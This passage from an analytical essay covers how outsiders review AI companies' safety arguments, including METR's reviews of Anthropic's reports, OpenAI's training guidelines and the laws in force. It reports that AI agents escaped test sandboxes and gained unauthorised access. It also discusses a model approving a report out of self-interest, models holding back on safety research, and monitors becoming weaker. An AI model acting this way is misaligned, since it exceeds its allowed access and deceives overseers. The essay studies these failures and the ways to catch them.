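METR reviewed the misalignment section first. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

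This kind of review can test whether the conclusion follows from the eight claims and whether the evidence, as described, would support those claims, but it cannot establish that Anthropic described the evidence correctly. The Nimrod safety case could have passed such a review if its false statement about fire suppression had been consistent with the rest of the document.

The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on 5 November. It drew on much more information than the first, because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

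Much of this disagreement was about whether AI had doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered an overall speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

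METR was right about the wording. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure) and was as likely to be too low as too high, there would be a 44% chance that the true value was above two. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high, which would lower that chance but would not make it negligible. A warning threshold is of little use if a company treats a result just below it as reassuring. In an assumption register, an estimate of 1.97 should trigger a review just as 2.03 would, because nobody can measure the difference.

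### Judging what a company leaves out

Anthropic says it redacts text from its reports if publishing it would directly increase the risk of misuse, or if it is commercially sensitive and the public benefit does not justify publishing it. In the pilot, Anthropic asked both METR and its own internal reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. This is a useful safeguard because, when deciding whether to redact commercially sensitive text, the company has to weigh its own interest against the public's.

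A reviewer who comments on a redaction has to check whether the passage fits one of the grounds for redaction, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether the remaining text is misleading without it. Text can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, as "not yet by a factor of 2" was true of an estimate just below two. If the passage has to stay secret, the reviewer can ask for a public sentence on how it affects the conclusion that doesn't reveal its content.

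METR's terms for the November work let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

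That reason has merit, because if rapid automated research is dangerous, publishing how to achieve it could add to the danger. But the same information is also valuable to competitors, so outsiders cannot tell whether safety or competition led to a given redaction. METR responded with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together.

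Readers therefore had to take the conclusions largely on trust. Suppose a reader initially sees a 20% chance that the risk isn't low, and expects METR to call it low 95% of the time when it is. If METR would also call it low 30% of the time when it isn't, a "low" verdict reduces the reader's 20% to about 7%. If METR would make that mistake 60% of the time, the 20% falls only to about 14%. If the evidence were public, other experts could check for such an error themselves, and readers would depend less on METR's reliability.

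Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had made a related argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because the science of loss-of-control risk has no settled methods and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm or reject. Financial auditors can report a verdict without publishing every receipt because their profession largely agrees on what the receipts have to show. AI evaluators do not yet have that agreement, so they need other people to see and debate their evidence.

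In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with volunteering much new information, including some he found alarming. His favourable view depends on the assumption that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. An outside reviewer with full access is the obvious person to test that assumption.

### Reviews from inside

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger also reviewed the pilot internally. Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team had access to the same information as the authors. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team checked the facts, analyzed many of the results itself and in effect wrote a critique. It disagreed with some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

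This was far more than QinetiQ did before signing off the Nimrod safety case. Internal reviewers also know where to look and can read things that the company will not show outsiders. But they work for the company whose product they are assessing, as Boeing's delegated reviewers did. Publishing their critique under their own names helps, because they would later have to explain any serious fault they had missed or played down.

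Anthropic added a third kind of reviewer to the August report, Claude, whose review takes up about two pages. An AI model can read a long report quickly and notice contradictions that tired people overlook, but its approval is much weaker evidence that the report is sound. If a misaligned model wants Anthropic to continue using it, a path runs from its review through Anthropic's decision to something it values, so it has an incentive to approve the report. An aligned model would also approve a sound report. If both would write the same favourable review, the review scores zero on the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby describe.

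Specific criticisms from Claude are more useful, because people can check each one without trusting the model. Anthropic could learn more from them by planting a few known errors in a draft and counting how many Claude reports. If it reports few, its silence about the rest of the draft would be weak evidence that the rest is correct. Even if it reports most of them, it could still be withholding errors that matter to it.

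### Working inside the company

On 15 October, five days before the first review of the August report, Anthropic announced that a METR team would have "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and a workspace. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them like colleagues.

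Anthropic gave up the right to veto what METR publishes. It can still require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. These are better terms than Jurkovic and colleagues had. However, the November studies describe a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories in the announcement. Whether Anthropic keeps to the narrow categories in practice will matter more than the announcement.

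A reviewer with this kind of access can test claims that someone who reads only the report has to accept, such as its account of how training worked. The reviewer can ask the engineers who built a training task whether the model could edit its tests, or choose one claim and trace it to the raw results, as the Canadian regulator's staff did at Darlington. EconoTimes also reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is in early discussions with Anthropic about evaluation.

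### The dispute over METR's independence

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

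The next objection is that METR has financial ties to AI companies. METR refuses payment from them for its services but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It also has indirect ties to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient financed. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and was one of the four authors of the pilot report that METR reviewed.

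Gyges also doubts that METR is big enough. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees; Anthropic has thousands. Finally, METR has no legal authority over Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time.

METR answers the first two objections mainly by disclosing the terms of its reviews, including unflattering ones. For example, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement, relying largely on information from Anthropic, and told readers that Anthropic had been able to edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR also has other sources of income, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

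Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so qualified outsiders should see the evidence and report on it. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture, so it relies less on METR.

METR's record gives some support to each side. In its reviews of the pilot, the Opus 4.6 report and both sections of the August report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. If the risk was low, a lenient reviewer and an accurate one would both have agreed, so this agreement doesn't show which side is right. The disagreements are more informative, because a reviewer that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have written that a report failed to support its conclusion, or that a warning threshold might already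 have been crossed.

The objection about authority is harder to answer, and better disclosure would not resolve it. ONR can refuse permission to operate a nuclear plant, while METR can only publish its findings. METR also needs the companies' models and data, so a company can hurt it by withdrawing access. This looks like the operational dependence that Anthropic says evaluators should avoid. Six people inside Anthropic can find faults and publicize them, but calling them the equivalent of bank supervisors overstates their authority. A law could give evaluators some of the authority they lack by granting them a right of access that the company cannot withdraw.

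### One report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, assesses four companies instead of reviewing one company's argument. The companies had no right to approve what METR published. In METR's other reviews, Anthropic chooses the claims, their order and the first interpretation of the evidence. A reviewer who starts from about 70 pages in favour of one conclusion may find it hard to think of a claim beyond the eight already made. The Frontier Risk Report avoids this weakness, but METR had to build its own picture of four companies that know far more about their systems than it does.

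Even without a right of approval, the companies had some influence on the text. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It also offered companies what it calls a "silent exit option". If that let companies withdraw unannounced, those with bad results had more reason to do so, and the companies left in the report could look safer than the industry as a whole.

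METR stands by its conclusions and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. Setting those standards before an assessment begins would help most with comparisons between companies. Someone choosing between two companies' models needs to know which company has weaker safeguards, but an assessor that depends on both companies' goodwill has a reason to withhold that information.

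## OpenAI's guidelines for training runs and the duties set by law

Anthropic's risk reports, and METR's reviews of them, concern models that already exist. OpenAI wants developers to argue for safety earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

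OpenAI published the guidelines while it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. An agent had got online from an environment that was supposed to be offline, less than three months after a much more serious escape.

### What the documentation has to argue

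The argument has three parts, as 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site.

1. Alignment training makes misbehaviour less likely. The team reviews its training data both automatically and by hand, and adjusts the graders that score the model's work. AI agents look for training tasks that a model could exploit for reward, and repair them. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
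2. Containment limits what a misbehaving model can reach. Several layers of security protect the sandbox, the closed environment in which the model works, and the computers that run it. Red teams keep attacking these layers, and the company keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
3. Monitoring catches most misbehaviour of known kinds. Priority alerts have a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges one in time, the affected run pauses automatically.

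An incentive analysis belongs in the first part, where it could show which training tasks let a model gain reward in unwanted ways. It would also have to cover links between models. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading answers. If a faulty model grades another model's work, its faults become part of what the second model is rewarded for. A diagram of the second model's training would omit this if it showed the grader as a fixed rule.

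*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, puts containment and monitoring first for preventing harm during research. OpenAI does not yet rely on alignment alone at this stage, but relies more on it once staff use a model outside the sandbox. The learning claim therefore matters less during training than after release.

### Who can object and who can stop a run

After the training team writes its argument, someone else looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must reply to the report. In a safety case, the report's objections would be called defeaters.

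The argument then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. This is stricter than a majority vote, but its value depends on whether the reviewers examine the evidence independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they work independently, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time. If all three read only the dissent report, and it mentions the flaw half the time, they will spot it at most 50% of the time, no more often than a single reviewer would.

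The reviewers may also be less independent than their titles suggest. OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations last summer. According to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the safety teams now report to a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company has dismantled three safety teams. A head of safety whose manager runs research may find it hard to use a veto.

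Leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. The rule gives them a personal reason to care about safety, but it could backfire if OpenAI judged them by the number of incidents. Leaders could then protect their ratings by not reporting problems, which would keep the incident count down. It would be safer to judge them by how quickly they report problems and how well they respond.

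Auditors should have enough access to check whether the argument is true, and internal oversight bodies should be able to read it. These bodies include the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns over OpenAI's restructuring, reports early signs that the nonprofit is exercising too little oversight and may lack the staff and access to do better. It acknowledges that much of the relevant information is not public.

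The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a discovery, such as a new security hole, could invalidate the argument. An assumption register needs a similar rule and a list of the runs that rely on each assumption. Otherwise engineers may fix the hole in one sandbox while other runs continue in sandboxes with the same hole.

### Isolation that existed only on paper

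In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it assumed was cut off from the internet. The agents got out, compromised part of the company's research infrastructure, and reached Hugging Face systems. 日本時事新聞 reports that an unreleased research model of about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. An internal service failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. It later called the episode a "warning shot".

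At least two residual assumptions had proved false. Agents in the test could reach the outside world, and agents that were supposed to be separate could communicate with each other. This communication also undermines any calculation that treats agents as independent, such as an estimate of how often several will misbehave in the same run.

Anthropic's tests had a similar fault. The company told some of its models that they had no internet access when they did, and it has found four cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to outside systems during a test. The mistake also makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that attacks a real server thinking it is part of an exercise may be less dangerous than one that knows the server is real, although the damage to the server's owner is the same.

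At both companies, a causal influence diagram of the intended test would have had no arrow from the agent's actions to outside systems. Any theorem about that diagram would still be true, but the claim that the diagram matched the actual test was false. Engineers could have easily checked for the missing arrow by trying to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run and after every change to the network.

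The September incident tested OpenAI's improved monitoring. An agent working on a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff did not stop the job for two and a half hours because they were deciding what to do. Automatically pausing the job if nobody acknowledged the alert would have helped only if the deadline was under three minutes, since a person had responded by then.

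OpenAI has since added two independent layers of blocking, and it now stops a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. With September's detection time, the job would have ended after about 16 minutes. Detection accounts for almost all of that time, so speeding it up would reduce the total far more than speeding up the shutdown.

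### The ignored warnings and the dismissals

Months before the July incident, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models appropriately during tests. The New York Times, which viewed the messages, reports in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that the executives ignored them. Executives told the employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. Under the new guidelines, a dissent report making the same point would require a written reply.

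A dissent report is useful only if its author feels free to write it. The week OpenAI published the guidelines, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. The other two, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine internal records.

The two sides give different accounts of the dismissals. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Wang had been given access to an executive's e-mail for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak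 and Balesni say OpenAI cited their contacts with outside safety groups as the reason for dismissing them.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies on sensitive information. The company told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which include embedding outside auditors in the company and setting clear rules for staff who work with them.

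There is too little public evidence to show which account is right. Even if OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals could discourage dissent, because other staff cannot see the evidence either. Suppose one run in ten has a serious flaw, and the writer of a dissent report finds it 80% of the time. If writers always report what they find, a clean report leaves about a 2% chance of a serious flaw. If half of those who find a flaw keep quiet, the chance is about 6%, and reviewers could not tell that the clean report was less reliable.

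Koch (2026), who has worked inside a frontier AI company and now helps whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of leaving oversight to the companies. The argument does not depend entirely on the researchers being right, because a company that judges a dispute with its own employees will struggle to reassure staff. Sending each dissent report straight to an outside auditor would reduce the problem.

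### Safety research by a model that holds back

The guidelines rely on AI for part of the evidence. Agents look for flawed training tasks, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models attack its sandboxes. A model could do this work badly without reporting it. Suppose a set of training tasks contains 40 flaws and an agent working normally would find 32 of them. If it held back and found only 20, the number left in training would rise from 8 to 20, but the team would still receive a plausible report with a list of repairs.

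A safety case that uses AI-produced evidence therefore needs a side claim that the model tried as hard as it could. Reviewers could test this by giving the model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose, so that it believes only some are safety research. Suppose the model would complete 30% of the graded items in other work but only 20% in safety research. Reviewers would need about 300 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level. A staff member who reads a handful of the model's reports has little chance of noticing the gap.

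The test would also miss a model that held back under both descriptions, because there would be no gap between its results. Planted flaws would help detect this, provided the model could not tell them from real ones. Where a result supports a critical claim, people or a model from a different developer should repeat at least part of the work.

An incentive analysis could easily miss a model learning to do safety research badly. If training rewards good work equally whatever its stated purpose, the diagram contains no incentive for the model to do this. The model might still learn to, and the learning claim would then be false.

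Monitoring may also become less dependable. Developers rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Korbak and colleagues warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor this way. They want companies to avoid designs that would make such monitoring even harder, as long as safety depends on it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

AI companies began to publish safety policies voluntarily in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Lawmakers have since made parts of this practice mandatory.

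The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public safety or society. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for them to show compliance. A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time of release. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, explain the safety margins it has allowed, and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Such a report is close to a safety case with triggers for review, and a developer could include an incentive analysis in it.

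California's SB 53 requires less of an argument. It was signed by Governor Newsom on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TensorFeed. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

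| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who may see the argument | Who may reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines | Voluntary; OpenAI is putting them into practice | Senior reviewers, internal oversight bodies and auditors | Any of the senior reviewers, before the run continues |
| Safety chapter of the EU code | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Nobody has to approve it before release; the European Commission can later demand changes, impose fines or order a model off the market |
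| SB 53 | In force | The public sees the framework and summaries, with redactions; the state gets summaries on internal use | Nobody; the attorney general can sue over missing or false statements, or a broken framework |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The public sees the framework; a new state office oversees developers | Nobody; the attorney general can sue |

None of these laws gives an official the kind of power Britain's nuclear inspectorate had to refuse Sizewell B's software. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of these takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Under the AI Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

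The laws also focus on release, while OpenAI's guidelines concern training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules, and it applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was internal, and OpenAI had no plans to release it. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, it said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required. The company can therefore change those practices without breaking the law.

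Incident reporting rules also have gaps. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York will give them 72 hours. But if nobody is hurt, a model's escape counts as a critical incident in California only in narrow circumstances, such as when the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could reasonably disagree with the state about whether an escape qualified.

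SB 53 also protects safety staff who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about serious dangers. It does not list outside research groups such as METR, so it probably would not cover Korbak and Balesni's contacts with such groups, even if their account of the dismissals is correct.

### The dispute over mandatory review

Critics who want stronger rules object that companies still judge their own arguments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, calls for independent audit at one company because it is unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the company's executives. OpenAI's vetoes partly address this complaint for training runs, but executives hold them and no outsider can use one.

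Other critics think the existing duties go too far. Meta refused to sign the EU code in 2025, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. In the United States, opponents of state laws argue that companies should not have to follow different rules in each state, and President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Their point about duplication is fair, since a developer may soon have to describe the same model to regulators in Brussels, Sacramento and New York. A single format for safety cases would reduce that work without weakening the duties.

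Some people closer to the administration also want action. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staffer, criticises the government's approach but agrees that the government must do something about catastrophic risks. It says some officials and their allies spent the previous year downplaying those risks.

OpenAI has urged policymakers to establish lasting safeguards before AI outpaces the institutions that govern it. It has also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities (ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A developer that reached one of these limits would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone loses ground to competitors, which is a good reason for rules that bind everyone.

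The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI does not specify the limit or how a developer would pass. Those details determine whether the check could stop anyone. If each company judged its own safeguards, it would still be under pressure to approve its own model, even with a shared limit. A regulator with the power to refuse would need staff who could judge the safety argument, and British regulators have struggled to find such people even for older technologies. A legislature could begin by requiring companies to file their dissent reports, and the replies to them, with each safety argument. A small team of officials would then at least know which claims the company's own staff had doubted.
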